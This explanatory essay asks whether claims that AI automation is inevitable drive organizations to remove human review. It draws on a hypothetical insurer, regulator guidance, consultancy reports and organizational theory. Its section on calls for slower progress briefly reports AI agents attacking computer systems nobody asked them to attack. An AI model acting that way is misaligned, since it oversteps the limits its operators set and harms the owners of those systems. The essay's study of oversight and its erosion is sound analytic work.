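# Claims that automation is inevitable and the removal of human review in organizations

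## The claim, the terms and the rival explanations

Organizations that automate work often keep people to check the results, such as a clerk who countersigns payments, an engineer who approves code changes, or a manager who reads the job applications that software has ranked. As artificial intelligence (AI) does more of the work, some organizations keep these checks and others reduce or end them. One explanation for the cuts is that they result partly from an inevitability narrative, a story told in public or inside an organization that a technology is coming whatever anyone chooses and that people can decide only how fast. According to this explanation, the story leads organizations to buy automated systems and then remove the people who check them. This causal claim has serious rivals, since the same organizations also have budgets to meet, competitors to watch, and systems that really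 have improved.

The claims department of a hypothetical insurer settles 1,000 water-damage claims a week. An adjuster sets each payment, and one of eight examiners checks it before the money goes out. A software vendor tells the head of claims that within three years every insurer will settle such claims automatically, and that the department can only choose to be early or late. The head of claims repeats this to the board, and nobody asks whether the examiners' check could stay. Organization scholars would call this discursive closure, which means ending a debate by making the alternatives seem not to exist. Two other insurers have signed with the same vendor, which reassures the last doubters. This is an example of mimetic isomorphism, the tendency of organizations to copy one another when they are unsure what works. The purchase may also turn out to be a management fashion, a technique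 that many managers believe for a while to be the leading edge of good management because consultants, media and gurus say it is.

The insurer then goes through procurement, the process by which an organization specifies, selects, contracts for and accepts a system from a supplier. It accepts an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks and takes actions itself. The agent reads the claim, asks for photographs, sets the amount and sends the payment. For the first months, the examiners still look at every payment. This is human review, in which a person examines individual outputs or decisions before or after they take effect. Review is one form of human oversight, which covers any arrangement by which people can check, correct or stop an automated system.

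The insurer then builds the vendor's promised saving into its next budget, and six of the eight examiners leave. On a 37.5-hour week, this cuts the time for each claim from 18 minutes to four and a half. The two remaining examiners approve nearly everything, partly from automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) but mostly because they don't have time to study the photographs and ring a plumber. Their work has become nominal review, which exists on paper but leaves the reviewer without the time, information or authority to change the outcome. In the manual it shows its regulator, the insurer still promises to check every payment. This is decoupling, which means keeping a formal policy for outsiders to see while doing something different in practice. A year later the insurer removes the approval step, and hardly anyone notices.

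Vendors have made similar pitches to real claims departments. According to Claims Journal's *The Adjuster's Year Ahead* (2026), they were right that AI would make things faster, and 18 months of rapid adoption changed the adjuster's job without eliminating it. The consultancy BCG expects AI to make human intervention in insurance rarer but more consequential.

### Forms of oversight

The insurer could use people in four ways, and the ways differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

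| Form | In the claims department | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | An examiner releases each payment | The payment waits |
| Monitoring with power to stop | An examiner watches payments go through and can halt one, or halt the agent | The payment goes out |
| Sampling audit | An examiner reworks 50 of the week's claims after payment | Every payment stands, and so does any fault in the agent |
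| Appeal after the fact | A claimant disputes the amount and a person decides again | The first decision stands |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare approval to a gate, which nothing passes until a person acts, and monitoring to a switch, which lets a person interrupt a process that runs by default. The two are adjacent levels on an influential scale of automation. At level five the computer acts if a human approves, and at level six it acts unless a human vetoes within a limited time. Baum and Laux argue that this single step changes the kind of role the person has. At the insurer, the same examiner would sit at the same screen, so a headcount would not show the change, but a claim that nobody acted on would now be paid.

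Monitoring and auditing differ in timing. If examiners review the week's claims on Friday and the insurer pays them on Monday, they can still stop a bad payment, and Baum and Laux class that as monitoring with a delay. After the insurer has paid, an audit can only improve decisions in later weeks. Appeals can address individual decisions, and *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), includes both human intervention and contesting decisions among its safeguards. But appeals depend on complaints, which underpaid claimants may make and overpaid ones will not, so the insurer gets a skewed picture of its errors.

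Baum and Laux themselves use "human oversight" more narrowly, to mean oversight by someone who stands outside the process and is prepared and able to intervene. Having to click "approve" on every case does not make a person an overseer in this sense. The broader sense is more useful for studying the removal of human review, because organizations remove approval steps too. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a related framework by Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, divides oversight into monitoring, deciding and intervening. An auditor who finds errors every week but cannot get anyone to retrain or suspend the system is only monitoring.

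Giving up the gate is not always a loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends layering the forms of human review by stakes, with individual approval only for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people. It adds that nobody can approve each action of an agent working through a long task. This argument is convincing for small steps, such as opening a file or writing to a claimant, but the payment is a single step that a person can still approve first.

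### What counts as removal

The insurer can remove the check, reduce it to a sample, or let it become nominal. Removal is the easiest to document, because someone deletes a step or rewrites a manual. Reduction to a sample is harder to judge, because two examiners who rework 50 claims a week have an hour and a half for each and may find more errors than two who click through 1,000.

People who review only a small sample of cases can also lose the skill that makes their review useful. *The Institutional Window* (2026) sets out a model, which it credits to Singh and colleagues, in which people learn from the failures they handle and lose skill on the cases they do not work. To hold their skill constant, they must work a share of cases equal to γ/(φπ + γ), where π is the system's failure rate, φ the speed of learning from failures and γ the speed of forgetting. If φ is ten times γ, people must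 work half the cases when the system fails on one in ten, and 91 percent when it fails on one in a hundred. A more reliable system therefore requires a larger sample, the reverse of what most people setting budgets would assume. The basic formula assumes that people learn nothing from checking correct outputs, but a more reliable system still requires a larger sample as long as such checking teaches less than diagnosing a failure.

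Decay is the hardest to see from outside. Under the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to really influence a decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The regulator describes a hiring manager who is trained to review every candidate's score but concentrates on the "green" candidates and only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The regulator treats the red rejections as solely automated. UK law, in *Rights of the data subject*, also treats a decision without meaningful human involvement as automated, even if a person issued it.

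Most of the employers that ICO dealt with believed they had meaningful human involvement, but the evidence it saw indicated that in practice they did not. That is a reason for caution with self-reported figures. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), for example, cites government research on organizations that use AI, in which 84 percent say they check automated outputs, 67 percent report significant checking and 2 percent report no oversight. According to earlier ICO guidance relayed by Data Protection Report (2019), a better sign that review is not meaningful is a reviewer who routinely agrees with the system and cannot show a genuine assessment. Routine agreement alone is not enough, because a careful reviewer will also often agree with a good system.

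Job cuts are weaker evidence than they seem that organizations are removing human review. US insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November 2026, the sector's highest monthly total on record, compared with 649 a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reports that employers across all industries attributed 28 percent of that month's cuts to AI. But an industry total counts salespeople and payment examiners alike, and cuts are relevant to the removal of review only where the lost jobs involved checking. An insurer can also remove the check without announcing any cuts, by moving all eight examiners to the sales desk.

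### The three links

The causal claim is a chain, and each link can break separately.

1. Decision makers believe the narrative.
2. The belief changes budgets, targets or purchases.
3. Those changes remove review.

The head of claims might tell the board what the vendor says without believing it. The board might believe it and still buy nothing this year. An insurer that buys the agent might keep all eight examiners and settle claims faster.

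Research on the first link is thin. In a review of AI adoption at work, Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026) write that the literature rarely explores how organizations come to accept AI, and they then assume for their review that organizations are already willing. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (2026) offers suggestive accounts of the second link. User interface designers described managers who made most of the decisions about AI tools and sometimes invested with blind trust in the efficiency they expected. In these accounts belief led to investment, but it was belief in a benefit, and a manager can expect a tool to save time without thinking its arrival is inevitable. The designers also described market pressure to adopt AI in organizations that had limited trust in the technology.

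People looking at purchase figures can easily overlook the third link. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) distinguishes three things: an organization's choice to procure and deploy a tool, an individual's choice to consult it, and reliance, the rate at which people replace their initial decision with the tool's output. For example, an insurer can own an agent that its examiners overrule every day.

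### The rival explanations

Perhaps the insurer dropped the human check because the agent performs well enough. In that case, we would expect the insurer to have compared the agent's errors with the examiners' before the decision, to drop the check one type of claim at a time where the agent's error rate is low enough, and to restore it where errors rise. If the insurer instead acted on the narrative that automation is inevitable, we would expect it to set the date from a plan or a target and to drop the check just as quickly for claims the agent handles badly. Managers could only act on what they knew at the time, so an agent that proves accurate two years later does not show that they dropped the check for that reason.

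Managers may instead want savings and cite AI as the reason, which critics call AI washing. Duneja (2026), in *The AI layoff question*, reports that the airline Qantas announced 850 job cuts and the outsourcing of some functions overseas as part of an AI-driven overhaul, and that a union accused it of using AI to launder the cuts. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) notes that investors often reward cuts that look like part of an AI strategy, which gives firms a motive. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026) judged the evidence patchy. A savings target older than the AI plan, or cheaper staff elsewhere doing the same checks, would support this explanation. If the inevitability narrative were the cause, review would be removed even in a department with money to spare. Both can be present, since a finance director who already wanted the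 cut may find it easier to defend as inevitable. In that case, the examiners would have gone even without the narrative.

Competition is a third explanation. A rival insurer with lower costs can cut its premiums and take customers, whatever anybody believes about the future. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a less obvious form of this pressure. Each automated task saves a firm an amount s but reduces demand by ℓ, because displaced workers spend less. With N equal firms in the market, each bears only ℓ/N of that loss, so its most profitable share of automated work is (s − ℓ/N)/k, where k measures how fast automation gets harder (the share cannot fall below zero or exceed one). The firms together would do best at (s − ℓ)/k. The gap widens as N grows and disappears under monopoly, although a monopolist may still automate. Each firm's best choice depends on how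 many rivals it has but not on what they do, so even a firm that ignored all talk of a race would over-automate.

If competition drives the removal of human review, insurers in crowded markets should drop it sooner than near-monopolists with the same system, and a public agency without competitors should face no such pressure. Removal in an organization protected from competition is evidence against this explanation, but doesn't by itself show that claims of inevitability led to the removal.

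Finally, reviewers may stop checking without any prompting from managers. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) extends work by Bastani and Cachon on why this happens. Suppose the system errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e catches an error with probability q(e). A wrong result gets through with probability p(1 − q(e)), so effort makes a difference only in the fraction p of cases. If the employer pays a bonus only for correct results, the bonus needed to keep a given level of effort worthwhile grows as 1/p. It becomes a hundred times larger when errors fall from one in ten to one in a thousand, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Good system performance therefore contributes to the decline of review, which makes this rival explanation hard to separate from the first.

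The order of events helps distinguish these explanations. If reviewers become less careful on their own, they spend less time on each case and agree with the system more often, while staffing, targets and instructions stay the same. If the narrative is the cause, budgets or targets change first. At the hypothetical insurer, six examiners left before the remaining two began approving claims with little scrutiny. This suggests that the change began with management, but not whether management believed automation was inevitable, wanted to save money or feared competitors.

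### A forecast and a decision drawn from it

The forecast that AI use will grow may be true, but it does not justify removing a particular human check now. AI capability has risen fast, and some forecasts of growing use have come true. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7 percent in 2023 to 20.2 percent in 2025 in countries with data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A commentary in ThePrint points out that vendors profit when buyers think AI is inevitable, but a forecaster's interest does not make the forecast wrong.

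To make the decision, the head of claims needs facts about the department that the forecast doesn't provide: how often the agent errs on water damage, what the examiners catch, what it costs when they miss something, and what the insurer would lose by waiting another year. The forecast can even be a reason to keep human review. If the agent goes from 1,000 claims a week to 10,000, a fault that underpays one claim in fifty hurts 200 people a week instead of 20, so an examiner who would spot it is worth more than before.

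## What consultancies, vendors and executives say

The wording of the inevitability narrative is the easiest evidence to find, because consultancies and executives publish so much of it. In *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers*, Leonardi and Jackson (2004) developed a way of reading such texts by studying two contested mergers of the dot-com years. Qwest, a five-year-old internet company, bought US West, a telephone company with 25 million customers, and the internet provider AOL bought the media group Time Warner. They collected nearly 250 newspaper articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches, press releases and official statements, and arranged the material by date to reconstruct the story that company officials told.

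That story was technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course and changes society in predictable ways. Leonardi and Jackson think the research on technology counts against this belief, but they are interested in what executives can do with it whether or not it is true. They looked for three themes taken from earlier work on determinism in history.

One argument is that technology drives change and people respond to it. A Qwest board member said of fiber optics, "We can't do anything to change it," and concluded that the company might as well benefit. Talk like this closes debate because it hides the person who made the decision, such as a chief executive whose plan shareholders could question.

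Claims of inevitability also treat the course of change as fixed. Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's chief executive, spoke of customers who weren't shopping online "yet", implying that they eventually would. Executives at AOL and Time Warner said that the television, the computer and the telephone were already blurring together, so merging the companies merely followed the trend. Anyone who objected seemed to be opposing something that would happen anyway. Leonardi and Jackson call this argument curious because the executives also held that convergence needed the merged company. If so, convergence could presumably have failed to happen without the merger.

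The last theme is progress as an unarguable good. Nacchio said the merged company was moving from "a culture of entitlement" to one of "growth and service". This made people who preferred the old US West seem opposed to progress, and nobody had to discuss whether the merger would improve telephone service.

To explain how the themes produce discursive closure, Leonardi and Jackson use six mechanisms that the communication scholar Stanley Deetz described in 1992.

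| Mechanism | How it ends debate | Example from the mergers |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualification | Only certain people count as entitled to speak | Few officials spoke publicly, and all of them were senior |
| Naturalization | People mistake a human product for a fact of nature | Executives described many separate products as one evolving "it" |
| Neutralization | Values disappear behind apparent facts | Talk of destiny left no room to discuss consumer choice |
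| Topical avoidance | Awkward subjects stay off the agenda | Qwest kept quiet about US West's poor reputation for service |
| Legitimation | A grand social value replaces local reasons | Both companies appealed to the "New Economy" |
| Pacification | Speakers take up an objection, then turn to things nobody can change | Both companies answered worries about competition with the digital economy |

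The study is stronger evidence that executives tried to close debate than that they succeeded. The same newspapers quoted analysts who attacked the Qwest deal and a campaigner who compared the power of AOL Time Warner with control of the railroads. Leonardi and Jackson also don't compare these mergers with one in which executives talked differently. Much of what they quote defends deals the companies had already made, so it shows executives using claims of inevitability to justify decisions but doesn't show whether those claims helped them decide.

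Some of the forecasts were right. The head of AOL's television service predicted that televisions would contain computers and get their content over the internet, as they now do. But a correct forecast about the internet didn't settle whether an internet company should buy a telephone company. *Technological Grounding* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2009), a follow-up that added interviews with Qwest's public relations officials, reports that the merged company posted a $3.3 billion loss shortly after its first anniversary. It cut nearly 12,800 jobs by the end of 2001. The whole telecommunications sector was collapsing at the time, so the loss doesn't prove that the merger was a mistake. The executives didn't change their language during the collapse, and only their successors began to criticize the irrational exuberance of the internet years.

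Leonardi (2008), in *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management*, extends the argument to the introduction of technology in multinational companies. Leonardi argues that the relationship between a technology and the culture that receives it is open, but deterministic talk makes it look settled, which powerful people can use to advance their interests and marginalize others. The argument is theoretical and the paper doesn't test it, but it applies directly to human review. Introducing an AI agent at an insurer doesn't determine whether examiners keep their approval step.

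### Consultancy reports

In *Seizing the agentic AI advantage* (June 2025), the consultancy McKinsey told chief executives that "the time for exploration is ending". The report's evidence is weaker than that claim. McKinsey concedes that most companies saw no material effect on earnings from generative AI. Only one of its three client cases describes a gain already achieved, at a bank where early teams cut the time and effort of modernizing old software by more than half. The second system was not yet in production, and the third was a proof of concept. One could as easily conclude that companies should keep exploring. McKinsey stands to gain if they stop, since the cases advertise QuantumBlack, its AI arm.

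McKinsey's explanation of slow adoption resembles disqualification. The firm writes that teams and middle managers resist because they fear disruption, are uncertain about their jobs and are unfamiliar with AI. It lists inaccurate output among the technical obstacles, but not among managers' reasons for resisting.

McKinsey's example of a hypothetical call center shows most clearly what it recommends for human review. Without AI agents, generative AI tools that assist the human staff increase productivity by 5 to 10 percent. Adding agents to the existing process saves 20 to 40 percent of the time. Rebuilding the process around agents, so that they issue refunds and reorder goods themselves, cuts the time to resolve a problem by 60 to 90 percent. People come in "only when agents detect uncertainty or exceptions". These are estimates for an imaginary company, but in them the largest savings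 depend on taking people out of routine cases. People also see only the cases an agent flags, so nobody reviews a refund to the wrong customer if the agent detects nothing unusual.

McKinsey's *The agentic organization* is more explicit about review. It predicts that compliance officers and leaders will set policies and monitor outliers "rather than conduct line-by-line reviews". It recommends that companies design processes for AI first and then "selectively" bring people back in, which means they would have to justify each human check instead of justifying its removal. McKinsey also expects agents to control other agents, with some challenging outputs and others enforcing policy.

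McKinsey writes that human oversight "will remain essential", but a few sentences later it describes governance as a potential bottleneck to productivity, because the amount of oversight that people can provide will cap the use of agents. It reports that two to five people can already supervise 50 to 100 agents. If five people supervised 100 agents and each agent finished ten tasks an hour, each person would have 18 seconds per task. They could sample the work or watch for alarms, but hardly review it. McKinsey Quarterly labels a similar team of five "human oversight". The label is accurate in the broad sense of the term, but a buyer can learn little from it about how much the team checks.

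The same report comes close to presenting AI adoption as inevitable. McKinsey tells leaders that they "cannot wait for perfect clarity". It treats regulation, public acceptance and the appetite for risk as influences on the pace of adoption, and says little about the possibility that a regulator or a board might decide against a particular use. The report makes some concessions, including that "not everything needs agentic AI". McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* adds that people will "still be central to getting the work done".

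Panas and Karlsson (2025) acknowledge in *Emerging ideas for leaders*, a McKinsey newsletter, that most chief executives had yet to see bottom-line value from AI agents. They call this a "trough of disillusionment", a phrase from a model of technology hype in which recovery follows the trough, and suggest using the time to make essential decisions. If poor results are a stage on the way to success, it is hard to see what result would count against the forecast. Models have improved a great deal since, so they may turn out to be right, but a manager deciding in 2025 whether to keep human review needed to know what the agent could do at the time.

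In *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?*, the accounting and consulting firm EY expresses both certainty and caution about autonomous AI. It says the question is "no longer whether people will accept autonomous AI" but how quickly. It cites a consumer survey in which 13 percent of Canadians had recently used AI that acted for them and seven in ten considered human oversight essential. EY classifies Canada as a "Lagging Market", which implies that every country is heading in the same direction. It also tells business leaders that they "will not decide whether AI becomes more autonomous".

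On the same page, EY's chief executive, Janet Truncale, asks for "continuous oversight", and EY calls override and human escalation core features of accountability. It advises companies to slow down where safeguards are lacking. EY leaves leaders more choice than McKinsey does, since they can still decide where to constrain autonomy as well as how fast to expand it. But Truncale justifies oversight by saying it lets organizations "expand autonomy with confidence". Much of the control EY describes belongs to customers, who can review, override or opt out. A company could give customers all of these options without having any employee check the system's decisions.

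A firm that sells both technology projects and risk advice has a commercial reason to send this double message, though it may also believe both halves. This creates a practical difficulty in decisions about removing human review, because a manager can quote either half to a board. Accenture, another consultancy, offered similar material in January 2025. *Accenture Releases New Report on AI and Autonomy* (Smith, 2025) relays the firm's advice to prepare for "an imminent world" in which AI is everywhere and acts autonomously.

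### Executive memos

Executives who tell their own staff that automation is inevitable can back the claim with rules. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told employees in spring 2025 that he did not think it "feasible" to opt out of learning to use AI, and that "stagnation is slow-motion failure". He presented the skill as unavoidable mostly because of growth, arguing that in a company that grows 20 to 40 percent a year, everyone must improve at least that fast just to keep their place. The gains he named were better software for merchants and much higher productivity for employees.

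The rule most relevant to review requires teams to show "why they cannot get what they want done using AI" before asking for more staff. A team that wanted another person to check AI output would therefore have to show that AI couldn't do the checking, which is difficult before anything has gone wrong. Lütke gives no instructions for checking AI output. The only reviews he mentions are performance and peer reviews, which would now include questions about each employee's use of AI. The research firm Forrester objected to a different line, which made "reflexive" use of AI a baseline expectation. Its *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* advises being "judicious, not reflexive".

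Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, wrote in an April 2025 memo that the shift to AI was "not a question of if or when" because it was already happening. According to the text in BusinessGhana's *Duolingo will replace contract workers with AI*, the company would rather accept "occasional small hits on quality" than move slowly while waiting for perfect technology. This passage is the closest the memo comes to discussing review, and it is unusually frank in accepting some loss of quality. Von Ahn says the change would benefit learners, who would otherwise wait decades for new content. The company would also save money, since the rules that Willison (2025) reproduces include gradually ending the use of contractors for work that AI can handle. Teams would get new staff only if they could not automate more of their work.

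Memos like this one then circulate as evidence of a trend. The investment firm BOND reprinted von Ahn's text in *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeping its urgency but cutting its main qualification, his admission that Duolingo would not rebuild everything overnight and that some things would take time. BOND also cut the line about contractors, which contained the memo's most contentious consequence. Coacci (2025) reports in *Duolingo CEO admits his controversial AI memo 'did not give enough context'* that von Ahn had retreated a little by August and was insisting that the company had never laid off full-time employees.

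Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, speaks as both an employer and a seller of AI services. In an annual letter to shareholders, Jassy predicted that generative AI "is going to reinvent virtually every customer experience we know", and wrote that early uses, such as customer service and translation, focus on productivity and "cost avoidance". In *Andy Jassy is the perfect Amazon CEO*, Del Rey (2025) reports that Jassy told employees in June 2025 that AI was coming for their jobs and that they should embrace it. Del Rey places the message in a "looming gen-AI cost-cutting era", and the shareholder letter supports that reading. When an executive openly gives savings as a reason, the claim that AI is inevitable may have little effect on the decision, although it may make the decision easier to announce.

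### Product launches as proof

Vendors reinforce the claim that automation is inevitable through their products as well as their words. McKinsey cites launches by three software companies as evidence that the move to agents is "already underway". Microsoft was building agents into its office and business software through its Copilot Studio tool, Salesforce was expanding Agentforce to coordinate several agents, and SAP was rebuilding its platform to support agents through its assistant, Joule. McKinsey infers that the future of enterprise software is "agent-native".

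A launch is poor evidence of what customers will do with a product, though it is good evidence of what vendors want to sell. The inference still has some merit, because a company may get agents without a separate purchase when a vendor adds them to software the company already uses. McKinsey notes that switching on Microsoft's Copilot can be as simple as extending an existing contract. Getting the feature may then be close to inevitable for that customer, but someone still has to choose the separate setting that lets it send payments without approval.

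McKinsey is also much more certain about the direction of automation than about particular products. In *The agentic organization*, it warns that a company that commits to one vendor may have outdated technology within weeks, and concludes that companies need flexible systems. For a department that can wait, the warning is also a reason to buy later.

### Calls for slower progress and a brake

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that treats the speed of AI development as a choice. "We must slow the pace," he writes, so that work on risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He argues this because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work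 inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to accept such evaluators without waiting for other companies. If possible, companies in democratic countries would then coordinate with each other, and later governments worldwide would do the same.

*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to accept outside evaluators too. This was a real departure from the language of racing, and few texts that claim automation is inevitable include a commitment to let outsiders check companies' work.

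Amodei still accepts part of the inevitability narrative. He writes that not building the technology would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, so the main thing left to decide is how fast and how carefully to build. His plan concerns the development of new models, so a company could follow every step of it while its customers dismissed their payment examiners. The motives of those who call for restraint deserve the same scrutiny as those of consultancies. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch.

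In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella (2026) argues that companies using AI should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. He also argues that the company stays responsible for what the model does, whatever assurances the provider gives. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes seven principles, including an "emergency brake" that requires an authorized person to always be able to pause a model or shut it down in the middle of a task.

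Nadella's view conflicts with McKinsey's confidence in agents that control agents. He accepts that models can usefully test one another but warns that a company may end up with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model watches another. He wants the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. So in late 2026 a leading vendor was asking for more human control than a leading consultancy had asked for. But Nadella's brake only lets an authorized person monitor the model and stop it, and the model carries on if that person does nothing. An insurer could install the brake and still remove the examiner who approves each payment.

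### From words to beliefs and decisions

These texts are a poor sample of what executives say, because journalists and investors repeat the striking memos, and a chief executive who decided to keep every reviewer would be unlikely to make the news. People with nothing to sell also use deterministic language. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) finds it in a lecture by Senator Bernie Sanders, who opens by saying that everybody agrees AI will transform the world. Sanders then proposes higher taxes on the wealthy and a 32-hour week without loss of pay, so people can evidently accept the premise and still want more control over the result.

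It is harder to tell from a text whether the writer believes a claim than whether they stand to gain from it. Lütke wrote his memo for employees and published it only when it was about to leak, so it is somewhat better evidence of what he believes than a brochure would be. Even so, a chief executive who privately doubts the forecast might write the same words to get reluctant staff to try a tool. Silence doesn't show doubt either, since an executive who fully believes the forecast might say nothing for fear of alarming staff.

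Knowing when a memo appeared would help more than reading it more closely. A memo that appears after a company has cut its reviewers can justify the cut but cannot have caused it. Even an earlier memo may still follow an unpublished savings target. At the hypothetical insurer, board minutes and budget drafts could show whether anyone raised the vendor's three-year forecast before the board decided to let six examiners go, and whether anyone asked what would happen if they stayed.

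## Why organizations follow one another: theory and company data

A director might vote to buy the agent because two other insurers had bought it, even if the board never discussed the three-year forecast. Sociologists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s. Their theories explain how a technology can spread through an industry where few people are sure it works, and predict what happens to inspection.

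### Adopting for legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that companies and public agencies adopt many of their departments, rules and programs to gain legitimacy, which means that outsiders accept the organization as proper and competent. Legitimacy brings money and support and improves an organization's chance of survival, even if the structure does nothing for the work. Meyer and Rowan use this to explain findings that did not fit the standard theory, which held that organizations set up these structures because they coordinate work efficiently. Researchers kept finding organizations where employees broke the rules, decisions had no effect, and inspection was too vague to coordinate anything.

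Meyer and Rowan call the shared beliefs behind such structures myths. A myth in this sense can be true, but people take it for granted instead of checking it case by case. Their examples include technologies. An organization that uses an accepted method of accounting or data processing looks modern and responsible, and it can better defend itself against a charge of negligence. They also describe economic analyses that perhaps nobody reads or believes, but that help to justify a plan to investors and, if the plan fails, let managers show that they followed a prudent procedure. In the same way, a head of claims who bought an AI agent because every insurer would soon have one could defend the decision if the agent failed, since other insurers would have made the same mistake.

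Conforming causes problems because accepted structures often get in the way of the work, and one accepted belief may contradict another. An organization could respond by refusing to conform, cutting itself off from outsiders, admitting that its structure doesn't suit its work, or promising to reform, but Meyer and Rowan think each of these would lose it support. They think organizations more often turn to decoupling, which leaves employees to settle among themselves how to get things done.

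Anyone who compares a decoupled organization's formal rules with its actual work can expose the gap between them. Meyer and Rowan therefore expect such organizations to keep inspection to a minimum or turn it into a ceremony. In their account, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. People instead assume that everyone else is competent and acting in good faith, which Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence. Outsiders such as boards, accrediting agencies and government departments often cooperate by accepting credentials and stated goals at face value. Meyer and Rowan don't regard this as fraud, because people committed to an organization often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

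Myths matter more where output is hard to appraise, as in schools or research departments, than where customers can easily judge a product and efficiency often decides who succeeds. Meyer and Rowan argue for the theory from examples. They propose ways to test it, such as checking whether banks lend more to firms whose plans come with economic projections, but they run no tests themselves.

### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

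Six years later, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field become so alike. In *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), a reprint of their 1983 article, they argue that the state and the professions had replaced the competitive market as the main force behind bureaucracy. They describe three kinds of pressure that make organizations similar. Coercive pressure comes from the law and from organizations a firm depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when they are uncertain, and such copying reassured the last doubters at the hypothetical insurer. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn similar methods in their courses and take them from one employer to the next.

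Each kind of pressure in this theory could push an insurer toward automation or toward human review, though people often cite the theory to explain why firms rush into a technology.

| Pressure | How it could remove human review | How it could protect human review |
|---|---|---|
| Coercive | A parent company orders every subsidiary to settle claims automatically | A regulator requires a person to approve each rejection |
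| Mimetic | Insurers copy a rival that says it pays claims without examiners | Insurers copy a rival that has hired its examiners back |
| Normative | Managers learn on courses that a second check is waste | Auditors treat a second signature as ordinary good practice |

Claims that automation is inevitable would work mainly through the mimetic process, in which organizations copy one another, and mostly in departments that are unsure how good the agent is. A department with two years of its own error data has less reason to copy others.

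### Fashions and the firms that sell them

Copying can explain how a technique spreads, but not who chose it in the first place or why it later goes out of favor. Abrahamson's theory of management fashion addresses both. Managers want to appear rational and up to date, and consultants, business schools and the business press compete to supply techniques that meet this demand. Because a technique stops looking new once everyone has it, suppliers have to keep introducing new ones.

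Abrahamson (1996) argues that technical and economic forces compete with social and psychological ones to shape demand for management fashions, whereas social and psychological forces alone shape demand for fashions in clothing. Managers follow these management fashions partly because markets or technology have changed, their organization has fallen behind, and they want to learn what might help. The theory therefore allows a fashionable purchase to be sensible too, which makes the theory harder to test.

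E. Burton Swanson and Neil Ramiller applied similar ideas to information technology. In *The Organizing Vision in Information Systems Innovation* (1997), they argued that vendors, consultants, journalists and users develop a shared idea of what a new technology is for. This "organizing vision" explains the technology, supplies reasons to adopt it, and attracts the people and products needed to make it work. In *Innovating Mindfully with Information Technology* (2004), they distinguished firms that work out what a technology would do in their own circumstances from firms that adopt it "mindlessly", relying on the general story. A mindful insurer would test the agent on last year's water-damage claims, rather than cite the number of insurers that have signed. Ping Wang, an information systems researcher, similarly argues that a concept's popularity in public discussion itself increases adoption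 of the technology behind it.

Some companies sell such visions. Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied one of them, the analyst firm Gartner, in *The Business of Expectations* (2010). They called these firms "promissory organizations" because they produce and sell knowledge about the future. Gartner advises both buyers and vendors of technology, and the "trough of disillusionment" in McKinsey's newsletter comes from Gartner. The people who read an analyst's forecast can make it come true. For example, if Gartner expects a category of software to grow and enough buyers budget for it as a result, the category will grow.

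In *Combining social shaping of technology and communicative action theory*, Pozzebon, Titah and Pinsonneault (2006) argue that managers at companies buying enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems join suppliers and consultants in closing debate about them, a process similar to discursive closure, and that assumptions of inevitability keep it closed. ERP software runs functions such as finance, purchasing and personnel in one system. The paper draws on 22 interviews with senior people who worked on ERP at client companies, software suppliers and consultancies. It also identifies points where debate can reopen, including employees' daily use of the system, later decisions inside the company, and groups of users who organize. The interviews illustrate a theory and can't show how often any of this happens, but they suggest that buying a system need not settle what happens to the people who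 check its output.

### A false report that comes true

A small model shows how much a report about other firms can matter. Suppose ten insurers would each buy an agent once they see enough others with one. One would buy without seeing any adopters, two would buy after seeing two, and the other seven would buy after seeing three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine, respectively.

The insurer that needs no example buys first. The others all need to see more than one adopter, so the process stalls. Then a trade magazine wrongly reports that two insurers have adopted. The two insurers that were waiting for two adopters now buy, which brings the real total to three. The insurer that was waiting for three then buys, and the process continues until all ten have bought. A correction could stop this only if the magazine printed it before the two insurers bought. After that, there are three real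 adopters, which is enough for the process to continue without the error.

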